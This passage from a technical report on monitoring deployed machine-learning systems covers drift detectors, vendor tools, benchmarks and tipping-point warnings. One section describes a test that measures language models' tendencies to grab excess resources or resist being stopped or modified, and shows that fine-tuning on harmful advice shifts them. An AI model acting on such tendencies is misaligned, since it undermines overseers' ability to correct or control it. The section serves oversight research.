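Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* lists five built-in signals for models that work on tables of data: changes in the inputs, changes in the predictions, missing or out-of-range values, changes in how much each input contributes to the predictions, and performance against the true outcomes. The last signal requires true outcomes, according to Microsoft's *Monitor the performance of models deployed to production*. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* describes similar monitors for inputs, predictions and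 contributions.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, closed its SageMaker Model Monitor to new customers on July 30, 2026, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics*. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends open-source replacements that compare each input with the training data and calculate accuracy once true outcomes arrive. By default, one replacement raises an alarm when more than 30% of the inputs have drifted, another when more than 5% have, and a third when accuracy falls below 80%. AWS expects customers to adapt these limits, which are conventions, not calculations of when a particular system would fail.

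Official guidance does not settle the limits either. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the US standards agency NIST. They found no trusted standards for monitoring methods. Their list of unsolved problems includes detecting drift, choosing baselines and alarm limits, and handling late or missing labels.

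### Four standard detectors

The population stability index (PSI) divides the range of an input into bins. It compares the share of recent data in each bin, p_i, with the share in the reference, q_i:

PSI = Σ (p_i − q_i) ln(p_i/q_i)

In the earlier example of a bank's fraud filter, genuine payments start out evenly spread between 80 and 120 euros. Two bins, split at 100 euros, each hold 50% of them. After the average rises by 10 euros, the lower bin holds 25% and the upper one 75%, so the PSI is 0.25 ln 2 + 0.25 ln 1.5, or about 0.27. A PSI above 0.25 counts as a major shift under a common rule of thumb. However, the filter only blocks payments above 140 euros, so it is not yet blocking any genuine ones.

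The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins. For every value x, it compares the share of recent data below x, F(x), with the share of the reference below x, G(x), and takes the largest gap:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

In the same example, D is 10/40, or 0.25. With n payments in each sample, the difference is significant at the 5% level if D exceeds about 1.36√(2/n). That requires a rise of about 7.7 euros with samples of 100 payments, but only about 24 cents with samples of 100,000. An operator with heavy traffic will therefore get alarms for shifts too small to matter.

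The cumulative-sum detector (CUSUM) usually follows a model's error rate. It adds up the amounts by which each value x_t exceeds the expected value μ plus an allowance k, and it never lets the sum fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k)

The alarm goes off when the sum S_t exceeds a limit h. Suppose the baseline error rate μ is 10%, the allowance k is 1 percentage point and h is 5 points. If the daily error rate jumps to 13%, the sum grows by 2 points a day and the alarm goes off on the third day. If the error rate climbs by 0.1 points a day, the alarm goes off on day 20, when the error rate is 12%. Without noise, an error rate that settles at 10.9% never triggers the alarm.

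Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) keeps a window of recent values and tries different ways of cutting it into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

ε = √[½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ)]

it raises an alarm and discards the older part. Here n is n₀ + n₁, and δ controls how readily the detector gives false alarms. With δ = 0.002 and a window of 1,000 predictions cut in half, the error rate in the two halves must differ by 17 percentage points. With 10,000 predictions, a difference of 5.8 points is enough.

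### Level, rate and lag

What an alarm measures depends on what it uses as a reference. This classification of existing tools follows from the theory in the earlier sections:

| Comparison | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recent inputs or predictions with a fixed reference, such as training data | Level | How fast the change happened |
| One window of inputs with the window before it | Rate multiplied by window length | Any drift that stays below the limit in each window |
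| Accuracy on newly labelled data | Lag, approximately | Anything since the newest labels |

Google Cloud's endpoint monitoring calculates its baseline when the operator creates the monitoring job, and recalculates it only if the operator updates the training data. The measured drift is the same whether the inputs took a week or a year to move a given distance from that baseline.

Google Cloud's tool for stored features compares each snapshot of the data with the previous one, according to *Monitor features*. For categorical features, it measures the largest change in any category's share, and the default alarm limit is 0.3. Suppose the tool runs weekly and the share of customers who pay by phone rises by 25 percentage points a week. The share goes from 0 to 100% in four weeks, but the tool raises no alarm because every comparison gives 0.25. A monthly comparison would easily detect the same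 drift.

Microsoft's default falls between the two kinds. Its reference is past production data, and it uses the full dataset unless the operator shortens the window. Under steady drift, the average of all past data lies about halfway between the starting point and the present, so the measured distance keeps growing but is only about half the true distance from the starting point. For input drift, Microsoft recommends training data as the reference, which would make the monitor a level alarm.

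ADWIN can catch slow drift because its window grows. If the error rate climbs by 1 percentage point per 1,000 predictions from the start of the window, the formula gives an alarm after about 11,000 predictions, when the error rate has risen by 11 points. At a tenth of that speed, the alarm comes after about 53,000 predictions, when the error rate has risen by about 5 points. These figures leave out noise. Slower drift therefore takes longer to detect, but the error rate rises less before the alarm.

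Accuracy on new labels comes closest to measuring lag, since an adapting system that falls behind usually makes more mistakes. But it only approximates lag, because accuracy also falls when the task gets harder for every model. The labels may also be incomplete. If the bank never learns whether blocked payments were genuine, every genuine payment with a label is one the filter let through, so its measured accuracy on genuine payments stays at 100% until it blocks them all.

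Label delay matters most during a sudden failure. Suppose lag measurements in the standard model arrive one time unit late. At a drift rate of 1.1, the latest available measurement is 1.4 when the system passes the frozen threshold at a lag of 2, and it is still slightly below 2 when the system escapes.

### Why no limit on the input works in the standard model

In the standard model, a steady drift at a rate of 0.9 is safe over any distance, but at a rate of 1.1 the system escapes once the input has moved about 9.9.

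An alarm with a limit above 9.9 would therefore go off too late for the faster drift, and the slower drift would still set it off eventually. With a lower limit, both drifts set off the alarm at the same input value, so the operator can't tell from the alarm which one is dangerous. A limit of 2 would catch every rise that can tip this system, but a rise of that size over a century would also set it off.

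The PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance also do not distinguish rises in the input from falls, and falls are harmless in this model. Comparing windows one time unit apart would distinguish the two steady drifts, because the input moves 0.9 between windows in one and 1.1 in the other.

The argument applies to systems that can follow their input. The bank's filter is fixed, so the average payment is the right quantity to monitor, and a limit of 120 euros would trigger an alarm just as the filter starts to block genuine payments.

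### Delays and false alarms under gradual drift

Detectors also need time to recognise a gradual change. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) tested ten detectors at their default settings on 16 data streams and found that they generally did worse on gradual drift than on abrupt drift. On one synthetic stream with gradual drift, they also compared three detectors that monitored the errors of three learners. One of these detectors, DDM, raises an alarm when the error rate increases significantly. The ranges below cover the three learners.

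| Detector | Drifts missed | Average delay, in examples | Average interval between false alarms, in examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 20–40% | 405–603 | 4,365–9,728 |
| CUSUM | 30–60% | 841–2,858 | 28,891–91,195 |
| DDM | 40–80% | 358–2,689 | 1,408–238,456 |

The average delay covers only the drifts that a detector found. DDM's delay was shortest, at 358 examples, with the learner for which it missed 80% of the drifts. Its false-alarm interval also varied by a factor of about 170 between learners, so an operator cannot assume that a published figure will hold for another model.

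Over all 16 streams, ADWIN ranked highest for finding drifts but was relatively prone to false alarms, while DDM gave few false alarms but responded slowly. Adjusting a detector's alarm limit doesn't remove this trade-off. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) explains that a lower limit brings earlier detection but more false alarms.

*What Changed?* (2026) reports an attempt to eliminate false alarms by tuning each detector on data without drift. No setting of DDM achieved this. Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, achieved it only at a setting that missed every drift in SEA, a standard synthetic stream. The tuned ADWIN missed 60% of those drifts. Even after tuning, the detectors that monitor errors raised alarms when the inputs had changed but the rule for the correct answers had not.

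Real data make calibration harder still, because they often drift in the background. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* set alarm limits that gave false alarms in 5% of runs on shuffled data. On two real streams restored to their original order, the same limits gave false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs. Limits calibrated on the original order removed these false alarms, but the detectors then missed almost all of the deliberately added errors. In another of the paper's tests, gradual drift lowered the detection rate by only a few percentage points.

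The scoring rules in such tests can also overstate how well a detector performs. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* counts the time allowed for detecting a gradual drift from the end of the transition, so an alarm after the drift has finished can count as correct. Such an alarm may come early enough to schedule retraining, but a system that tips during the transition would already have failed.

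### Separating harmful from harmless shifts

Several recent methods try to measure how much a shift harms the model instead of how far the data has moved. Detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model, so *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the shift on older data with known labels and measures the model's performance there. To do this correctly, the method has to separate real changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the inputs. In experiments with simulated faults, this separation generally improved the estimates. Because the labels are old, the method cannot detect changes in the correct answers themselves.

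*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful if it raises the model's expected loss too far above its normal level. The method tests for such a rise while limiting the probability of a false alarm. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a method that needs no labels during deployment. It samples several plausible versions of the model and tracks how much they disagree about new inputs, on the assumption that disagreement accompanies errors.

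Such methods would reduce the bank's false alarms, because its filter loses no accuracy during the first 20 euros of price increases. For an adapting system, they estimate the damage so far but do not show whether the system will catch up when the drift stops. In the standard model, two systems with the same lag can end up differently if the drift is slowing for only one of them.

### An instrument for changes in language models

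Language models can also change in ways that accuracy does not capture, such as becoming more willing to comply with dangerous requests. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, developed a test for changes in a model's dispositions, meaning its stable tendencies to behave in particular ways. The test compares two versions of a model using three sets of questions:

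- 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more resources than its task needs, each in six wordings
- 30 questions about whether it would accept being stopped or modified, also in six wordings
- 35 harmful requests that it should refuse

A second language model classifies the answers, and the result is the difference between the two versions' shares of acceptable answers. To measure noise, Kaplan asked each version every question twice. On self-interest, a version's two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance at the 5% level.

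Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as one the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, it was about 3 points in Qwen3.5-9B when the model reasoned before answering, 6.5 to 8 points when it did not, and 8 to 11 points in Llama 3.1 8B. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. A better classifier would help little, because most of the noise comes from random variation in the models.

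To check the test against known changes, Kaplan trained copies of Qwen on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of acceptable answers about self-interest, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
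|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

An operator who tested only with reasoning would find no change up to a harmful share of 75% and then a sudden drop. Without reasoning, the same models change steadily as the harmful share rises. The drop is a level effect, although it resembles tipping, because each column is a separate copy with the same amount of training and nothing changed over time.

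Averages can also hide a change. In a preliminary run with seven dispositions, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points.

Kaplan induced these changes by training and did not follow a deployed model over time. An operator could repeat the test every month, but each result would be a level, and the operator would have to calculate the rate from the differences. If the smallest detectable change is 3.2 points, a drift of half a point a month takes more than six months to detect with two tests. Detecting that the drift has sped up requires at least three tests. If their errors are independent, one month's change must differ from the next month's by about 5.5 points to be detectable. The same unmodified model also scored up to about 3 points differently on different servers, which adds further uncertainty.

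## Monitoring lag and the rate of change

Level alarms cannot show whether an adapting system will keep up with a change. According to the theory, that depends on four quantities: the drift rate (how fast the moving equilibrium shifts), the recovery time, the lag, and the remaining distance to the tipping threshold. Under slow drift, the predicted lag is the drift rate multiplied by the recovery time. Comparing the lag with the distance to the threshold shows how much further the system can fall behind before it tips.

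### Estimating the four quantities

The estimation methods below are inferences from the theory, and nobody appears to have tried them together on a deployed model.

To estimate the lag, an operator can train a comparison model from scratch on the newest labelled data, then test it and the live model on the same recent examples. Both models do worse if the task has become harder, but only the live model does worse if it has fallen behind. The gap in accuracy is therefore a better measure of lag than the live model's accuracy alone. Suppose the test has 1,000 examples, and on 10% of them one model is right and the other is wrong. The standard error of the gap is then about √(0.1/1,000), or 1 percentage point, so the test cannot reliably detect gaps much below 2 points.

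The comparison model also lags a little. If its training data cover the past four weeks, it fits the conditions of about two weeks ago, so the gap leaves out the last two weeks of drift. A shorter window reduces this error but provides less training data. The gap also understates small lags because, near the optimum, the extra loss grows with the square of the lag, so halving the lag cuts the extra loss to a quarter.

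The operator can also measure the drift rate by running comparison models from successive months on the same inputs and counting how often their answers differ. Two models trained on the same month's data with different random seeds will also disagree on some inputs, so only disagreement beyond that baseline is a sign of drift.

The disturbance test described earlier gives J, the fraction of a disturbance that remains after each update. The recovery time is −1/ln J updates, which is 9.5 for J = 0.90 and 12 for J = 0.92. A small error in J therefore changes the estimated recovery time most when recovery is slow.

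The distance to the threshold is the hardest to estimate. Larger disturbances can locate a threshold, but a model's weights can move in millions of directions, and a random disturbance may miss the direction in which the drift pushes the system. Earlier saved versions of the system lie roughly in that direction, so the operator can load one from some weeks ago, run it repeatedly on current data, and check whether it catches up. The oldest version that catches up roughly indicates the largest lag from which the system could recover if the drift stopped. This is a practical form of the threshold-instability test, which compares earlier stable states with later thresholds.

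The test would work for the bank's fraud filter. Suppose the average payment has risen by 70 euros over a year and the live filter has kept up. A saved filter from when the average was 50 euros lower catches up after two retrainings, but one from when it was 60 euros lower never does. As in the disturbance test, each old filter must be retrained only on payments it would have let through.

| Quantity | How to estimate it | Cost | Main source of error |
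|---|---|---|---|
| Drift rate | Disagreement between comparison models from successive periods | One full training run per period, with fresh labels | Random differences between training runs |
| Lag | Accuracy gap between the live model and the newest comparison model | The same training runs, plus recent labels kept for testing | The comparison model's own lag |
| Recovery time | Small disturbance of a copy | Two copies running side by side for a few recovery times | Slow directions that the disturbance misses |
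| Distance to threshold | Earlier versions running on present data | Several runs, each lasting several recovery times | Directions in which the system has not yet moved |

A comparison model is the right reference only if the live system would settle at the best model once conditions stopped changing. A recommender or a self-labelling model may settle elsewhere, so the operator can instead run a copy of it on data from the current period until the copy stops changing, and use that as the reference. If the copy settles in a bad state but an earlier version recovers on the same data, the live system has probably already crossed its threshold.

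### How long the operator has to act

We can use the standard model to convert these measurements into deadlines. Suppose the system starts at the bottom of the well, y = −1, and the drift rate is 1.1, slightly above the critical rate of 1.

| Time | Lag | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | The lag is a quarter of the way to the frozen threshold |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | The lag is growing at its slowest, 0.1 per time unit |
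| 6.5 | 1.32 | Last chance to save the system by slowing the drift to 0.9 |
| 7.6 | 1.71 | Last chance to save it by slowing the drift to 0.5 |
| 8.0 | 2.0 | Last chance to save it by stopping the drift |
| 9.0 | Unlimited | The system escapes |

If the real system recovers in a week, one time unit is two weeks. The operator then has 13 weeks to slow the drift to 0.9 or 16 weeks to stop it, and the system escapes after 18.

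The deadlines follow from the boundary worked out earlier. At a drift rate r below 1, the system recovers only if y is below √(1 − r), which is 0.32 at a rate of 0.9 and 1 when the drift stops. The safe lag limit therefore depends on how far the operator can slow the drift. An operator who can stop it at once could in principle wait until the lag is just under 2. One who can only slow it to a rate of 0.99 has to act before the lag reaches 1.1, which happens at time 5.0.

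Delays use up part of this time. If labels arrive one time unit late and a response needs another unit to take effect, an alarm set at a lag of 1.0 leads to a response at time 6.0, only half a unit before the deadline for slowing the drift to 0.9.

A lower lag limit gives more time but also more false alarms, because any steady drift faster than 0.75 eventually produces a lag of more than 0.5. Safe and dangerous drift are also hard to tell apart early on. At time 0.8, the lag is 0.4 for a safe drift rate of 0.9 and 0.5 for a dangerous rate of 1.1. By time 4.0, the difference is easier to measure, with lags of 0.66 and 1.0. Combining a lag alarm with a rate alarm would help, since the drift rates differ from the start.

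Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin (2026), in *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping*, use the same reasoning to build a general warning signal. They calculate which states will recover and which will tip under the rest of the expected change, then measure the system's distance from the boundary between them. In the standard model, this boundary sets the deadlines in the table. The calculation requires the system's equations, its present state and the future course of the input, but not the system's past.

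Ritchie and colleagues tested the signal on a small model of the Atlantic circulation. The inflow of fresh water rises for 100 years, stays high for 300 and falls back over 200. Without noise, the circulation survives this change, but it collapses if the fall begins 100 years later. With noise, some runs collapse even on the original schedule. They scored each warning signal by the probability that it ranks a random run that collapses above a random run that survives. This score, the AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect signal.

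At the end of the 100-year rise, every signal tested scored about 0.5. The distance to the boundary scored close to 1 by the time the fresh water began to fall. The recovery rate estimated from fluctuations stayed near 0.5 until then and later dropped below it. Salinity in the North Atlantic worked almost as well as the distance to the boundary, but only with an alarm limit that changed over time in the right way, while the distance worked well with a fixed limit of zero.

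The early scores show a limit on any forecast of this kind. The researchers knew the equations and all the future input, but could not tell during the first century which runs would collapse, because the outcome still depended on later noise.

For a planned change, such as a rollout to new users, the operator of an AI system could approximate the method without knowing any equations. The operator would make many copies of the live system in its current state, run them through a simulation of the rest of the plan, and count how many fail. The accuracy of the estimate would depend on how closely the simulated data matched the real data.

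### The Koopman residual

An operator who cannot simulate the future needs a signal from the data alone. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping*, from August 2026, proposes one that uses the record of both the state and the input. It is named after Koopman theory, which describes a nonlinear system through the linear evolution of many quantities calculated from its state. The method has four steps:

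1. Choose a list of quantities, such as recent values of the state, the input, and products of the two. A neural network can also learn suitable quantities.
2. Fit a linear rule that predicts all of them one step ahead.
3. Keep only the dominant patterns in that rule.
4. Measure how far the predictions miss. The typical error is the residual, and the researchers recalculate it as a window slides along the record.

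The argument for the residual starts from the stepwise equation for lag used earlier, where d is the equilibrium's movement during a step, and adds a term ε for noise and nonlinear effects:

new lag = J × old lag + d + ε

The paper proves that

residual ≥ (‖Qd‖ − ‖Qε‖) / ‖C‖

where Q picks out the part that the retained patterns cannot represent and C is the rule for calculating the lag from the chosen quantities. The proof assumes that such a rule exists and that the retained patterns capture the recovery term. If the equilibrium moves in a way that the linear rule cannot reproduce, the residual must therefore be large.

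The theorem does not work in the other direction. Noise or a poor choice of quantities can also raise the residual, and a system can lag far behind with no residual at all. The paper gives an example of the second problem:

new x = ax + u, new u = u + r

with a between 0 and 1. With a = 0.9 and r = 0.01, the equilibrium moves by 0.1 per step and the lag settles at 1. The residual is exactly zero, because the system is linear and the fitted rule predicts it perfectly. This system has no threshold and cannot tip, but the example shows that the residual measures unpredictability instead of lag.

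The researchers tested the method on the standard model, a small ocean model and the Bautin oscillator, which circles around a moving centre and can escape from it. In the rate-induced tests, variance generally rose whether or not a run tipped, and so did autocorrelation in the oscillator. The residual rose much more in the runs that tipped, and it separated the two groups better than the classical indicators did in all three systems.

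The result is less convincing because the input changed faster in the runs that tipped than in those that survived. It changed twice as fast in the standard model and the oscillator, and more than three times as fast in the ocean model. The residual is calculated from the input, so it may partly have reflected this difference in speed. A simple alarm based on the input's rate of change could have separated the same runs. A harder test would use the same input for both groups, so that noise determined which runs tipped.

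A test on a full climate model comes closer to this. In ten runs of a NASA model under one emissions scenario, the Atlantic circulation stayed relatively strong in eight and weakened severely in two. The residual rose earlier and more strongly in those two, with a marked increase around 2150. However, only two runs tipped, and the result depended on the input the researchers chose. They used the flow of sea ice through the Denmark Strait, which earlier research had already linked to the weakening. Some other inputs they tried separated the runs less clearly.

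The paper also acknowledges that a rising residual is hard to interpret without surviving runs for comparison. Climate scientists have no such runs for the real ocean, but the operator of an AI system could produce some by running copies through a slower version of the same drift.

### Networks that learn to recognise tipping

In *Deep learning for predicting rate-induced tipping*, Huang, Bathiany and colleagues (2024) simulated the standard model many times with the same ramp, slightly below the critical speed, but with different random noise, so the noise determined which runs tipped. About 37% did. They then trained neural networks on 60,000 runs that tipped and 60,000 that did not, to predict from the record before tipping whether a run would tip. Variance rose in both groups, and neither variance nor autocorrelation distinguished them.

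The networks were right about 60% of the time 100 steps before tipping and 95% of the time 10 steps before, compared with 50% for guessing. In this model, 100 steps are one time unit, or two recovery times. The average predictions for the two groups differed significantly as early as 290 steps before tipping in this model, 130 steps before in the Bautin oscillator, and 1,000 steps before in the compost-bomb model. These longer figures are based on averages over large groups of runs, so they do not show that an operator could rely on a single prediction that far ahead.

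Huang and colleagues also found that the most recent values in the record influenced the predictions most. In the standard model, values from the period when the input changed fastest were also influential, which fits the theory.

The networks transferred fairly well to other speeds. Those trained at a ramp speed of 1.25 could predict tipping at speeds from 0.9 to 1.9 in the standard model. In the oscillator, they were accurate only near the training speed until the researchers added training data from the other two systems. Networks trained on one system also had some predictive skill on the others.

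The researchers trained a separate network for each lead time and cut each tipping record at a known interval before the event. In practice, an operator does not know whether or when tipping will happen, and so cannot choose the right network.

Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, use a single model, TipPFN, instead of separate networks. It takes a few example runs of a system and the new run as input, and makes its prediction without further training. They trained it on about 3.7 million simulated tasks, all involving bifurcations, so its training did not include rate-induced tipping. The table gives AUROC scores averaged over lead times of up to 80 steps.

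| Rate-induced system | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, one example | TipPFN, two examples | Trend in variance | Network of Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Bautin oscillator | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Compost bomb | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Atlantic box model | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.71 |

TipPFN scored 0.79 on average with two examples and 0.49, no better than guessing, with none. Without examples, it also tended to rank the surviving runs as more dangerous in two systems. Most of its skill on rate-induced tipping therefore came from the examples. The variance trend was worse than guessing in all four systems.

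The comparison favours TipPFN in two ways. First, TipPFN could use additional variables that responded to the input and to the true distance from the critical point. Sevinchan and colleagues acknowledge that this is part of its advantage. Second, the older network needs at least 500 steps of data, so the researchers had to stretch or pad shorter records. These altered records may explain why it scored only 0.27 on a system for which its designers had reported high accuracy.

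TipPFN's results on real recordings were mixed. It scored about 0.5 on brain recordings made before epileptic seizures, even with two examples, and 0.83 on a water flea population that was dying out. In simulations, examples from a different version of the same system lowered its accuracy, so an operator could not safely use examples from another company's model.

Predictors built for bifurcations are a poor substitute for predictors built for rate-induced tipping. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (Zhuge, Li and Chen, 2024) presents a method for estimating the input value at which a bifurcation will occur, with an average error of about 9% on simulated data. When Sevinchan and colleagues tested this method on the four rate-induced systems, it scored between 0.08 and 0.51.

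Operators may have no past failures to learn from. In *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces*, Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues (2023) address this by training a network only on data from before the transition.

None of these researchers tested their methods on a deployed AI system. An adapting model would be a difficult case because its state has millions of dimensions, and the operator would have to choose a few quantities to monitor. However, the operator can conveniently copy the model and generate as many example runs as the budget allows.

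### Responses and their costs

A company can slow some changes by delaying a new product, admitting new users gradually or limiting the share of generated text in its training data, but it cannot slow down spammers or inflation. Slowing a change also postpones its benefits, and if the change will soon reverse, slowing it can even cause tipping, as in the power-grid model.

**A staged rollout can prevent tipping.** In the standard model, a sudden rise of 6 in the input tips the system, but four sudden rises of 1.5 don't tip it if the operator waits about 2.4 time units, or five recovery times, between them. The lag is almost gone by the end of each pause, so an operator who still sees a lag has reason to wait longer. The rollout takes at least 7.2 time units, during which the company has to support both old and new conditions.

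Doubling the speed at which the standard model recovers also doubles its critical rate. At a drift rate of 1.1, doubling it before time 7.6 prevents tipping. A real learner can adapt faster by taking larger steps, which adds noise, or by retraining more often, which needs more computing power and faster labelling. Once a self-labelling model mislabels most items, faster adaptation would only make it learn its mistakes faster.

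Resetting to the original weights worked for image classifiers during test-time adaptation because those weights still performed tolerably under the new conditions. They may not after a long drift. If payments have risen by 70 euros since the bank saved its first filter, restoring that filter would put it beyond the 60-euro threshold and cause the failure the bank wanted to prevent. Resetting to a recent comparison model is safer, but it requires fresh labels and discards whatever the live system learned from older data.

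Falling back to a fixed model rules out rate-induced tipping but not level failures. The operator gives up adaptation and has to watch how far conditions move. The standard detectors are suitable for this.

An operator who can reverse the change may be able to recover a system even after it passes the frozen threshold. In the standard model, stopping the drift no longer helps after time 8.0, but moving the input back at a speed of 1 works until about 8.3 if the reversal lasts long enough. Lohmann describes a similar opportunity in climate systems that linger between two states after a rapid change, but the time they spend there is essentially unpredictable, so an operator cannot count on it.

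### When a small lag is misleading

Every alarm limit in the timetable depends on knowing the threshold and the future drift. The tests described above may miss the nearest threshold, and the future drift is often outside the operator's control. Close to the critical rate, even good measurements may not show whether the system will tip. Lohmann notes that in chaotic systems, almost identical runs can show the same warning signals and then end differently.

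A system can also fail suddenly after its lag has stayed small for a long time. Engineers know this from adaptive controllers, which estimate a machine's properties while controlling it. The control theorist Brian Anderson analysed the problem, called bursting, in 1985. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), large bursts of tracking error can occur when there are disturbances and the machine's inputs vary too little to reveal its properties.

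A simple example shows how. Suppose a controller tries to keep a quantity y at zero, and the machine follows

new y = y + u + noise

where u is the controller's action. The controller sets u = −ky, so that new y = (1 − k)y + noise. The ideal value of k is 1, and the loop is stable for any k between 0 and 2. As long as y stays near zero, the data say little about which k is best, and noise in the estimates can make k wander. At k = 1.5, the controller has used half its margin on that side, but the typical size of y has risen by only 15%. At k = 2.1, each error is 10% larger than the last and has the opposite sign, so y swings ever more widely. These large swings finally give the controller informative data. It corrects k, the error falls, and the cycle can begin again.

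Bursting can happen while outside conditions stay the same, so it is not rate-induced tipping. It is closer to the accumulation seen in test-time adaptation. A lag alarm on y would miss the danger for most of the time that k was wandering. An AI model that adapts for months to a narrow range of inputs might likewise lose abilities that those inputs don't require, and its measured lag would stay small until the inputs changed.

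Control engineers remedy this by keeping the inputs varied enough, relative to the disturbances, that the controller keeps learning the machine's true properties. Operators of an adapting model could similarly mix varied, correctly labelled examples into its updates and regularly test it on inputs that are rare in live traffic.
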